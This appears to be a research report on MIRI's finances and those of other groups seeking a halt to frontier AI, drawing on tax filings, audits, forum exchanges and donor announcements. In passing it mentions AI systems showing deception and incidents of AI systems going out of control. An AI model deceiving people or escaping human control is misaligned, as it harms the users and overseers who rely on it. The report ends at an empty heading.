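Readers of the EA Forum had been asking for years what MIRI did with its money. One pointed out that MIRI had ended 2022 with about $20 million in assets and 11 people on its payroll, while its website listed a workshop from 2018 and papers from 2015. Under the 2025 appeal, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the previous several years. For dangerous research, the reader suggested that MIRI leave out the content and report only the type of project, the hours staff had spent on it and whether it was still going.

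Duncan Sabien of MIRI answered that MIRI did publish some outputs and budget figures. He said it did not publish complete ones because it wanted to be able to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one, not because it feared speeding up dangerous AI. He thought the book had been a clear success.

Another critic was not satisfied and wrote that plenty of organizations change their projects often, such as the research group Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, which has run many different political campaigns. The critic said these two still had to answer questions about past results and costs to win over donors who care about effectiveness, and asked why a rational funder would choose MIRI over them.

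Sabien replied that MIRI first asks whether a project is worth doing and then looks for a way to pay for it. When its unrestricted money runs short, it turns to allies who might fund a particular project if MIRI makes a good case. He said MIRI was posting on the forum partly for historical reasons and partly to reach the few readers who already liked its kind of work. MIRI can raise money this way, without persuading thousands of skeptical strangers, because much of its income has always come from a few rich supporters.

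Other readers criticized its record of predictions. One quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in Asterisk Magazine, which faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for keeping the same conclusions even though AI had changed completely. Yudkowsky had once doubted that neural networks, which now underlie the most capable systems, had much potential. Sabien replied that the argument had never depended on which technology succeeded. He compared it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

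One reader, unpersuaded by the answer, pointed out that MIRI was predicting that everyone would die, which is much more specific than predicting that an AI would win. The reader said an AI might win and then make a deal with people, or might have no goals of its own and be as easy to direct as a tool. The reader thought such a precise forecast had to rest on how real systems work, and that donors could fairly hold MIRI's earlier mistakes against it. Sabien answered that current systems were already showing problems MIRI had warned about, such as deception.

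### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its $6 million goal. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete it. MIRI had first counted a shortfall of about $2.8 million, so the donor seems to have chosen the amount to fill the gap. Shortly afterward, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
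| About 350 donors, December 2025 | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF match | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Anonymous donor, January 2026 | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million | 61% |

The $16.3 million total was more than twice what MIRI had spent in any year from 2019 to 2025. MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves. Adding the new money to the $10 million it had expected to have gives about $26 million, two and a half times the expected amount. That would cover more than three years of spending at the 2026 budget. Without the two large gifts, MIRI would have had about $13.4 million, enough for twenty months.

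The two gifts greatly change the financial result of MIRI's turn to advocacy. In December, the new strategy seemed able to attract about as many people as the old research had and raise a little over half of what MIRI needed. A few weeks later, MIRI had more money than it had requested. Any conclusion about whether the campaign paid off financially therefore depends heavily on why two people gave, and neither has explained this publicly.

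### Moskovitz's $10 million

The gift was probably personal. MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. MIRI's list of contributors also suggests that the money did not come through Coefficient Giving. At the end of April 2026, the list still showed Coefficient Giving under its old name, with a total of $15,925,143, far too little to include both its earlier grants and another $10 million.

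That total is still about $1.1 million more than the awards Open Philanthropy is known to have made to MIRI by 2020. Open Philanthropy may have made a later award that went unnoticed. MIRI also says its totals include matching funds that a donor's gifts brought in, which could explain some of the difference.

Moskovitz could have given from several sources. He had a personal fortune of about $11 billion in late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and he and Tuna had roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures and more in donor-advised funds. A gift from a donor-advised fund could also carry his name. Good Ventures is a less likely source because a grant from it would normally have involved Coefficient Giving's staff. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* describes how the foundation has no staff of its own and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving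 on their grants.

Neither Moskovitz nor MIRI appears to have said why he gave. Tuna, explaining the couple's giving to AI safety, told Forbes that early accidents had led the United States to regulate nuclear energy almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She also said that managing AI's risks would require coordination "across companies and across countries". MIRI also wants countries to coordinate, but it wants them to stop the most advanced AI from being built, whereas Tuna described regulation as a way to keep a useful technology going.

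The gift didn't serve the couple's investments either. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year so that they could give away any large return and avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The campaign Moskovitz was helping to fund sought a worldwide halt to frontier development, which would probably make that stake worth much less and leave the couple less to give away.

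Moskovitz had also seemed an unlikely donor. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, he criticized the rationalist community, to which MIRI is closely tied. He wrote then that many of Open Philanthropy's staff probably disagreed with him and wanted to keep working with the people he was arguing with. So if concern about the rationalists had kept MIRI from getting money, much of that concern was his own, and he could make an exception. But he had not named MIRI among the groups he objected to, so he may never have needed to change his mind about it.

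Moskovitz gave the $10 million within months of the book's publication, but without a statement from him, the timing alone cannot show whether he was rewarding the campaign or how much MIRI's pessimism mattered. Other factors could also explain a gift at that time. He and Tuna had already funded $14.6 million in general support during MIRI's research years, so he knew MIRI before the campaign. By early 2026 he also knew that MIRI had missed its target, whereas in 2022 and 2023 it had plenty of money and was not asking for any. Rapid progress in AI may have made him more worried as well.

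### Plans after the gifts

In December 2025, MIRI (2025) advertised for two to eight new communications staff, whom it wanted to hire within three months. They would put its views in front of as many people as possible through several projects at once instead of a single book. After the gifts, MIRI said it could hire with much more confidence and carry out "ambitious plans".

In 2026 MIRI's writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. MIRI also published memos for policymakers, including one that collected Chinese officials' statements about international cooperation on AI and another on AI agents that could keep running without human help. It gave away 1,000 electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and encouraged people to send them to friends and family.

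In the autumn MIRI wrote about a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control, and calls by AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. These events gave it an obvious opportunity to ask for money, but it does not seem to have opened another fundraiser by early December 2026 or announced another gift as large as those at the start of the year. It had little need to raise more, because its reserves will not fall below its two-year target until the spring of 2027 if it spends $8 million a year and receives nothing more.

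## How other groups that call for a halt were funded

Several other groups want to stop or delay the development of the most advanced AI. They may not all be as pessimistic as MIRI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent might still want AI companies to wait until it is lower, and most of these groups publish demands but no probability estimates. Their finances still help show whether MIRI's experience is typical.

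### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is the richest of these groups, but it was a modest charity until 2021. In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave it $1,186,000 to fund more of the research proposals it had received. Open Philanthropy then gave it five general support grants between 2016 and 2020, totaling $726,000. The institute had impressed Open Philanthropy's staff with a 2015 conference that seemed to make prominent people take AI safety more seriously. The staff had less faith in its public campaigning. They doubted that its news articles would improve press coverage, and they saw only a weak link between its planned campaign against investment in nuclear weapons and government policy.

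In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency created as a joke. Longterm Wiki values the gift at $665.8 million. Buterin also gave to MIRI that spring.

Buterin apparently never meant to give that much. He explained the gift on the social network X in March 2026, and MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) summarizes his account. He thought the boom in joke currencies was a bubble and hurried to get his coins out of storage. He sold some for ether and donated to several causes, splitting the remaining SHIB about equally between the institute and CryptoRelief, the Indian Covid relief fund. He expected the institute to raise only $10 million to $25 million from its share, because there were few buyers for so many tokens. Instead, about $500 million worth of SHIB was turned into usable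 money. The article doesn't make clear whether the institute got all of this or shared it with CryptoRelief, but either way the institute probably got less than $665.8 million and far more than Buterin expected.

In 2023, two years after receiving the money, the institute published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that more than 33,000 people signed. AI companies did not pause. Buterin said the institute had since turned to cultural and political campaigning for faster regulation because it believed human-level AI would arrive soon. He acknowledged its concerns but disagreed with its methods. He worried that big, well-funded political campaigns could easily have unintended results, and that AI safety could lose credibility around the world if people came to see it as a way for particular companies or countries to dominate the technology. He preferred to fund open-source tools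 that would help people withstand a disaster, such as secure hardware, better cybersecurity and systems for detecting pandemics.

The largest gift in the field is therefore poor evidence that donors fund groups for raising alarm. Buterin gave before the campaign, underestimated the gift and later objected to how the institute used its influence. But the gift may have made the campaign possible. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls the donation "large and unconditional" and says that part of it serves as an endowment that helps guarantee the institute's independence. Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The institute did not have to consider whether funders would tolerate a call for a pause, as a group that depended on yearly grants would have.

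The institute has hardly needed other donors since. In 2024, the year after the letter, it received only $85,000 from individual and new donors and paid for nearly all of its $17 million in spending from the endowment. This shows that a famous open letter doesn't bring in large sums by itself, but not that people disliked the message, since the institute did little fundraising that year.

Most of the endowment seems to be held outside the institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* lists total assets of $11.8 million at the end of 2022 and $1.8 million a year later, a tiny fraction of the 2021 gift. Its *Financial Statements* shows revenue of $45.4 million in 2025, of which $45.2 million came from a related body called the Lightcone Foundation (a different organization from Habryka's Lightcone). The institute's executive director sits on that foundation's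 board. The transfer probably moved Buterin's money, or the returns on it, within the same network.

Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a site for grant seekers, says that the institute gave $162.6 million in 2025 to set up the Lightcone Foundation. The date or the source of the payment must be wrong, because the institute's audited accounts show only $26.7 million in grants that year, and it started the year with about $6 million in assets.

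The institute's spending rose from about $17 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, roughly three times what it spent on media and outreach the year before. Its campaigning therefore grew fastest several years after it received the money that funded it.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for laws to prevent an AI catastrophe but did not ask for a halt, which makes it a useful comparison. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than anything the center proposed, if governments could enact and enforce one. But when its lobbyists mentioned a ban or a pause to congressional staff, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

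The center instead wrote a model bill that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. The bill would also require the government to track large data centers and sales of AI chips. Green-Lowe pointed out that a government that suddenly decided to stop AI development would not know who owned the chips, and would need months to hire people who could find out. He wanted the government to be able to order a pause later without committing to one now.

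Four volunteers started the center in June 2023. By May 2025 it had ten employees and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe announced that without new donations he would have to lay off the whole team at the end of the month.

He thought the main cause was that the center's reputation among AI safety funders had "quietly plummeted". In 2024 several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He estimated that it took about 80 hours to recruit an employee and only one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary, so he hired as fast as he could. Then funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned him down or didn't answer. He had also asked MIRI and Scott Alexander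 for money, without success.

Green-Lowe said that none of the funders who turned the center down offered a specific criticism of its work. By his account, some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the center was not worth funding. He had reason to blame donors because his organization was about to close, and hiring mistakes also contributed to the closure. But he is less likely to have invented the refusals because he was asking the same funders for help and risked annoying them by naming them.

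People who replied to him suggested other motives. One, who worked in government relations, said journalists had been tying AI safety lobbyists to their funders, which made federal policy work riskier for well-known donors. Another suspected that many large funders owned shares in AI companies or were close to people who did, and so preferred projects that would not slow the industry. This commenter was not confident that this explained the center's troubles, and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, still funded groups that wanted to slow AI, including the center.

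The center's message can't explain the collapse. It called for binding rules to prevent catastrophe in 2024, when money was easy to get, and was still calling for them in 2025, after money had become harder to get. If anything, its second model bill, published in April 2025, was milder, because it relied more on private auditors in an effort to appeal to Republicans. The center's early donors gave after it had begun warning about catastrophic risks, but they didn't say publicly whether they agreed with its warnings.

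The appeal failed. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Center for AI Policy had shut down for lack of funding. The center's *AI Policy Weekly #77* said that in its last normal week, one employee finished estimating what the model bill would cost the government and companies to carry out.

### ControlAI

ControlAI is much closer to MIRI's position. It began in October 2023 under Andrea Miotti and has ties to Conjecture through people such as Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy. Its early campaigns included one against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI). Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction risk, and it wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI).

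In April 2026 ControlAI told donors what it could do with much more money. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimated that $50 million a year would give the group about a 10 percent chance of securing a ban within a few years, and that $500 million would raise the chance to about 30 percent. The three admitted that these probabilities came mostly from "gut feeling", though the plan was detailed. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, another six to work with state legislators, and as much lobbying in every other G7 country as ControlAI already did in Britain. About $16 million of that budget would go to advertising.

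ControlAI had fewer than 15 people in 2025. It said that more than 110 British lawmakers had backed its campaign and that one employee in Canada, with no previous policy experience, had briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. It cited such results to argue that it could grow simply by hiring more people. It said that MIRI's book had been excellent but that "you can't publish a book every week".

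It is unclear who funds ControlAI. Longterm Wiki reported that the group was trying to raise £1 million around the end of 2025 and had not disclosed any major funders. The best evidence comes from Germany's mandatory lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026). The entry for ControlAI's Washington office lists gifts of between €110,001 and €120,000 from February to December 2025, all from an organization called Secure Future Research. That would not have paid ControlAI's whole staff, so the entry probably covers only its American branch.

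Secure Future Research gave after ControlAI had begun to concentrate on extinction. Its unrestricted gift paid for ControlAI's general work, and the register does not record why it gave. A gift in response to the $50 million appeal would be much clearer evidence for claim (c), that people give because of the stated level of risk. ControlAI offers donors to that appeal little except a campaign to warn people about extinction and prevent it. They would get no tax deduction. ControlAI has no arrangements for accepting small gifts, and asks individuals to get in touch if they are considering $100,000 or more.

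### PauseAI

PauseAI organizes protests and volunteers in several countries to demand a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. A separate American organization, PauseAI US, campaigns for an international treaty for the same purpose. Both have always asked for a pause, so all their donors knew that position when they gave.

Other groups that call for a halt have raised little money. PauseAI, the international group, registered as a Dutch foundation in February 2024. The lowest funding scenario it published was €200,000. In December 2025 it asked for €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. That total would not cover one professional salary in most of the countries where ControlAI wants to hire lobbyists. The foundation's first financial year ran from its founding to the end of 2025, and PauseAI promised a report within six months of the year's end.

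In late 2024, PauseAI US had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Its founder, Holly Elmore (2024), wrote that she had been "caught off-guard" when the group received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), after getting several of the speculation grants that SFF makes ahead of a round. A year later, SFF offered MIRI the $1.6 million match, so it was not opposed to funding a campaign for a halt. Its recommenders must have had another reason for preferring MIRI, or have changed their minds in the meantime.

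PauseAI US survived, and in May 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $200,000 grant to it. According to the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), the money would be used to raise public awareness and emphasize the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." Few funders in these cases have endorsed a grantee's message so plainly. But the message gives no probability of catastrophe, and many people with moderate views could agree with it. The institute had also called for a pause itself, so it already shared the group's view.

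The money for the grant probably came originally from Buterin, although he had criticized large political campaigns two months earlier. The grant was less than 1 percent of what the institute gave away in 2025.

### How the sums compare

Technical safety groups that don't call for a halt can raise money from a wider range of sources. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, studies weaknesses in AI systems and tests ways to make them more reliable. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It named five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, SFF and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an association of leading AI companies. FAR.AI did not give a probability of catastrophe. It described the safety of advanced AI as a hard technical problem that research could help solve, and hoped to influence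 AI companies' standards.

Moderate advocacy can raise even more. Public First Action, a US nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic provided $20 million of it. Its organizers attributed the donations to a backlash against political committees spending heavily to defeat candidates who favored AI regulation. Many donors may therefore have been reacting to the industry's spending, with little thought of extinction.

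| Group | Latest figure | What it counts | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $80 million | Total raised by June 2026 | Stronger oversight of AI |
| Future of Life Institute | $45.4 million | 2025 revenue, nearly all from a related foundation | Called for a pause in 2023 |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Commitments made in 2025 | Make advanced AI safe through research |
| MIRI | $16.3 million | Gifts and match, December 2025 to early 2026 | Worldwide halt; extinction extremely likely without one |
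| Center for AI Policy | $1.6 million | Minimum yearly budget in 2025, which it failed to raise | Mandatory audits, no pause |
| PauseAI US | $200,000 | One grant, 2026 | Treaty to pause frontier AI |
| ControlAI, US office | €110,001–120,000 | Gifts, February to December 2025 | International ban on superintelligence |

The more pessimistic groups in the table did not consistently raise more money. MIRI, which makes the most pessimistic claims, raised about half as much as FAR.AI and a fifth as much as Public First Action. The two smallest sums went to groups that want a pause or a ban, though both figures are probably incomplete. But moderation didn't guarantee funding either, since the Center for AI Policy moderated its demands and still went out of business.

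The table can't show whether pessimistic groups receive more than comparable moderate ones, which is claim (a), because the groups in it are not comparable. FAR.AI was expanding from 15 researchers to more than 30, running international workshops and maintaining an office other researchers could use. MIRI mostly pays people to write, speak and study policy. The Future of Life Institute gives away more than half of what it receives, and its own work cost about $19.5 million in 2025. Public First Action has links to three political committees, one for each party and one for both, and a group can spend almost any amount on election advertising.

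The figures also measure different things. FAR.AI counts pledges that funders may pay over several years, whereas MIRI's total includes a single $10 million gift that may never be repeated. Much of the difference between groups depends on whether one very rich person gave to them. Without Moskovitz, MIRI would have raised $6.3 million, and without the endowment Buterin provided, the Future of Life Institute would have had almost no income.

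Being a 501(c)(4) nonprofit also makes fundraising harder, whatever a group says about extinction. These nonprofits can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction, and Green-Lowe said that SFF planned to put limits on its grants to them. ControlAI's American branch and the Center for AI Policy both chose this status. Public First Action has it too, but still raised $80 million.

A group's position also affects which funders it can approach. AI companies and their associations can support research on safer systems or moderate regulation without threatening their own business, but they have little reason to pay for a campaign to shut them down. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AI with human-level abilities. Calling for a halt would narrow a group's choice of funders in these ways even if every foundation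 ignored its forecasts.

Comparing grants from the same funder would remove some of these differences. SFF supported both MIRI and FAR.AI in 2025, but FAR.AI did not say how much of its $30 million came from SFF. Even that figure might not show which group's research a recommender thought was better, because a recommender who preferred FAR.AI's research might still have given it less than MIRI if it already had several large funders, as FAR.AI did.

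## MIRI's income year by year, rebuilt from tax filings

Claim (b) is that a group's income rises when it becomes more alarming. MIRI differs from other groups in so many ways that the better test is to compare its income from year to year. Most of the figures are in its Form 990s, the tax returns that a US charity of its size must file every year and make public. MIRI's returns are in ProPublica's free database under tax number 58-2565917, and its website has them going back to 2000.

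### Which lines to read

The first page of the form has nearly all the figures needed. Line 8 gives contributions and grants, line 9 fees from the charity's programs, line 10 investment income, line 11 other revenue, and line 12 the total of these. Line 18 gives total expenses, and line 22 gives net assets (what the charity owns minus what it owes). Line 8 matters most for claim (b), because line 12 mixes new gifts with returns on money that donors gave years earlier.

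Three later parts help with checking. Part VIII breaks revenue down further, and Part XI accounts for any difference between the year's surplus or deficit and the change in net assets. Schedule A repeats the charity's gifts for the past five years, so a reader can check older figures against a recent return.

Charities report their largest donors to the tax authorities on Schedule B, but most may withhold the names from the public. The public copy of MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, omits Schedule B. To identify donors, readers have to match the totals with announcements by MIRI and its funders. The EA Forum's profile of MIRI, for example, adds up the awards that three funders had published by July 2022: more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and more than $670,000 from Effective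 Altruism Funds.

Donor lists can be incomplete. In June 2026 MIRI named or described 12 donors who had each given at least $500,000. It left out Dustin Moskovitz, whom it had thanked for $10 million a few months earlier, and SFF, which had given more than $3 million.

Audited statements fill other gaps by separating money that MIRI could spend freely from money that donors had restricted. They also usually appear sooner than tax returns. MIRI's accountants finished the 2024 audit in June 2025, five months before MIRI signed its return for that year.

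### The yearly figures

The figures for 2010 to 2024 are ProPublica's extracts from MIRI's tax returns. The 2025 figures come from its audited statements, which count revenue a little differently.

| Year | Gifts and grants | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
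| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 |
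| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 |

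The 2024 figures match MIRI's own return. The gift figures for 2020 and 2023 also match Schedule A of that return to the dollar, and the 2022 figure is within about $5,000.

In some years, MIRI's revenue is a poor measure of the donations it received because it includes gains and losses from selling assets. MIRI gained $332,324 from asset sales in 2012, probably mostly from the sale of the Singularity Summit. In 2014 it lost $129,329 on asset sales, so its revenue was lower than its donations. It had kept part of Jed McCaleb's XRP as an investment, and a fall in XRP's price may explain the loss.

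### 2021, the $25.6 million year

MIRI's revenue in 2021 was more than three times that of any other year. When MIRI announced the two large cryptocurrency gifts it received, it valued them at $15,592,829 and $4,378,159, a total of $19.97 million, equal to 78 percent of the year's revenue.

We can check this against Schedule A of the 2024 return, which shows only $5,307,865 in gifts for 2021, $20,463,456 less than the contributions in the table. Charities use this schedule to test whether they have broad public support, and they leave out "unusual grants" so that one huge gift does not distort the result. The two cryptocurrency gifts probably explain most of the gap, but it is $492,468 larger than the amount MIRI announced.

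The difference comes from the terms of the anonymous gift, which made $2.5 million available each year from 2021 to 2024. MIRI's audited statements for 2024 show that $6,085,297 of the gift was still restricted at the end of that year. Adding the $10 million already released gives an original value of $16,085,297, which is $492,468 more than MIRI announced. MIRI must have recorded the tokens at their value on the day it received them and then sold them for slightly less, because it reported a loss of almost exactly that size on asset sales in the year it received them.

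With the gift at its recorded value, the parts add up to ProPublica's total.

| Part of 2021 revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gifts and grants | $5,307,865 |
| Anonymous gift of MKR tokens, when received | $16,085,297 |
| Vitalik Buterin's ether | $4,378,159 |
| Program fees | $10,270 |
| Interest and dividends | $271,965 |
| Loss on asset sales | −$495,133 |
| **Total** | **$25,558,423** |

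MIRI could spend only about $6.9 million of the two gifts in 2021 and had to hold the other $13.1 million, about two-thirds, for later years. Without the gifts, its revenue would have been about $5.6 million, $1.2 million less than it spent.

MIRI recorded the whole gift in 2021 because it uses accrual accounting, in which a charity counts a gift as income when it becomes entitled to the money, even if it must wait to spend it. Similarly, if a foundation unconditionally promises $3 million over three years, the charity may have to record nearly all of it in the first year, and its income will seem to fall sharply in the second. If the later payments depend on conditions, such as progress on a project, the charity records them only after it meets those conditions.

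MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy seem to have been spread over several years. The 2020 grant was $7,703,750, more than all the gifts and grants MIRI recorded that year, so at least part of it must appear in another year. The same is true of the $3.75 million grant from 2017, since MIRI raised about $3.4 million that year apart from cryptocurrency.

### 2024, when MIRI lived on its savings

MIRI's revenue was 94 percent lower in 2024 than in 2021, while its expenses fell by only 4 percent, to $6,508,701. The two cryptocurrency gifts account for part of the fall in giving, but other gifts also fell, from $5.3 million to $0.6 million.

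Most of the $1,534,913 that MIRI reported as revenue in 2024 did not come from donors that year:

- $595,907 in gifts and grants
- $619,340 in interest and dividends
- $274,675 in gains on investments and other assets it sold
- $44,991 in other revenue, mainly from sharing its office

Interest, dividends and gains on sales count as revenue because they give the charity more money to spend. They made up 58 percent of the total. A charity with large savings can therefore report a healthy income even in a year when it receives no donations. MIRI's savings came largely from the 2021 gifts, so its investment income in 2024 was partly a delayed result of the cryptocurrency boom.

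The audited revenue for 2024 is higher, at $2,065,433. It includes $558,102 in unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of investments that MIRI still owned. The tax return leaves these gains out of revenue and adds them to net assets separately. Comparing a tax return from one year with an audited total from another can therefore make income appear to rise when it didn't.

MIRI also receives money for AI Impacts, a separate research group. MIRI counts these grants as revenue when they arrive and as expenses when AI Impacts uses them. In 2024 MIRI recorded $310,550 in new money that donors had restricted to a purpose. The audit lists only three kinds of restricted money: the anonymous gift from 2021, funds for AI Impacts and a small balance for retraining programmers. The balance of the anonymous gift fell by exactly $2.5 million and the retraining balance fell to zero, so nearly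 all of the new money was probably for AI Impacts.

If so, more than half of the gifts and grants on MIRI's 2024 return were for another group, and MIRI itself received about $286,000, less than three weeks of its spending. By the same reasoning, AI Impacts accounted for about $561,000 of MIRI's expenses that year, or 9 percent.

From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million, including investment income. It covered the difference from savings, and its net assets fell by almost half.

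### Alarm, grants and the price of ether

The next table sets gifts to MIRI beside its most alarming statements, its largest grants and gifts, and the price of ether.

| Year | Gifts and grants | MIRI's statements | Large grants and gifts | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $5.8 million | Mainly about research | Open Philanthropy; cryptocurrency donors | Rose from about $8 to over $700 |
| 2018 | $5.5 million | Mainly about research | Open Philanthropy; an anonymous investor | Fell to $141 |
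| 2019 | $4.5 million | Mainly about research | Open Philanthropy | $131 at year's end |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | Research push "largely failed" (December) | Open Philanthropy's largest grant | Averaged $308 |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | "Incredibly grim" (late in the year) | Two cryptocurrency gifts; Open Philanthropy | Averaged $2,779 |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | "Death with Dignity" | None announced | Fell sharply |
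| 2023 | $1.2 million | Call for a shutdown in TIME | None announced | Well below its 2021 peak |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | "Shut it Down" becomes its stated objective | None announced | Passed $4,000 |
| 2025 | $2.3 million | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | None before the December appeal | Passed $4,800 |
| 2026 | At least $12.9 million | Campaign continues | Moskovitz; an anonymous donor | About $3,000 in January |

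None of MIRI's income peaks before 2026 followed alarm about AI. Gifts more than doubled in 2017 as the price of ether rose sharply and Open Philanthropy increased its support. The 2020 peak came when the price of ether was low, and Open Philanthropy's grants account for most of it. Those grants averaged $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, equal to 57 percent of everything MIRI received in 2020. The 2021 peak came from cryptocurrency, and Yudkowsky made his bleakest statements only after that money had arrived.

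Giving fell every year from 2022 to 2024, as the warnings grew louder. The 2022 fall was steep, with ordinary gifts $3.7 million lower than in 2021. The loss of about $4.4 million a year from Open Philanthropy is enough to explain that drop, without supposing that "Death with Dignity" drove donors away. Giving fell by a quarter in 2023, the year of the TIME article, and by half in 2024, when MIRI adopted its new strategy.

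Of the two other explanations, grants fit the years from 2018 to 2022 better than the price of ether does. Ether fell by about four-fifths in 2018, yet gifts to MIRI fell by only 6 percent. MIRI also gained little from high ether prices after 2021. The auditors recorded $9,582 in donated cryptocurrency in 2023 and $9,998 in 2024, although ether passed $4,000 that year. In 2025, when ether reached a still higher price, donated cryptocurrency came to $118,510. Some holders may have sold their coins and given cash, but MIRI's total gifts were too low for many of them to have given much. A boom seems to have helped MIRI only when a few rich holders already wanted to support it.

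### The campaign's first results

MIRI's outreach spending is a rough measure of how hard it was campaigning. It rose from about $948,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and $3.8 million in 2025, when it exceeded research spending. Gifts to MIRI halved in 2024, while outreach spending almost doubled. In 2025, gifts nearly quadrupled.

The December appeal produced most of the 2025 increase. Donors gave it $1,802,437, not counting SFF's match. If MIRI recorded all of that in 2025, it received only about $490,000 in gifts and grants from other sources in the year it published a bestseller. Some of that $490,000 was probably for AI Impacts too. MIRI can't have recorded the whole $1.6 million match in 2025, because the appeal raised $3.4 million with the match, more than MIRI's gifts and grants for the entire year. The rest of the match should appear in its 2026 accounts.

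Investments brought in more than donations for most of 2025. MIRI's earlier forecasts implied income of about $1.1 million before the appeal, but the audited figures suggest about $2.8 million over the year outside the appeal, including $1.8 million from investments.

Book sales and royalties brought in another $377,593. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising in 2025, compared with $250 the year before, and its outreach team's spending on contractors rose from about $101,000 to $989,000. Not all of this was for the book, but the figures fit MIRI's statement that the book cost more than it earned.

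The number of donors also measures the campaign's effect, and one rich person can't distort it. In late 2024 MIRI counted 4,488 distinct donors since its founding, and a later count was 4,813. If it counted them the same way both times, it had gained 325 donors, of whom 195 first gave in the December appeal and about 130 in the rest of the period, which included the publication of the book. MIRI had gained an average of nearly 190 donors a year over its first 24 years, so the campaign does not seem to have brought in a large number of new ones.

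### Yudkowsky's pay

Andreessen's charge was about individuals' pay as well as their organizations' funding, and Form 990 lists the pay of a charity's leaders and best-paid employees. MIRI reported paying Yudkowsky $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. His pay tripled in 2023, the year he called for a worldwide shutdown. Soares, MIRI's president, earned $236,614 in 2024, up from $166,575 in 2022.

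These figures are weak evidence that donors were paying MIRI to raise alarm, though a critic could reasonably cite them. Gifts to MIRI fell while Yudkowsky's pay rose, so the money came mostly from donations it had saved from before the campaign. MIRI had also paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902 in 2021, when it was still mainly a research organization. The returns do not include a reason for Yudkowsky's increase.

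### How far the series can test claim (b)

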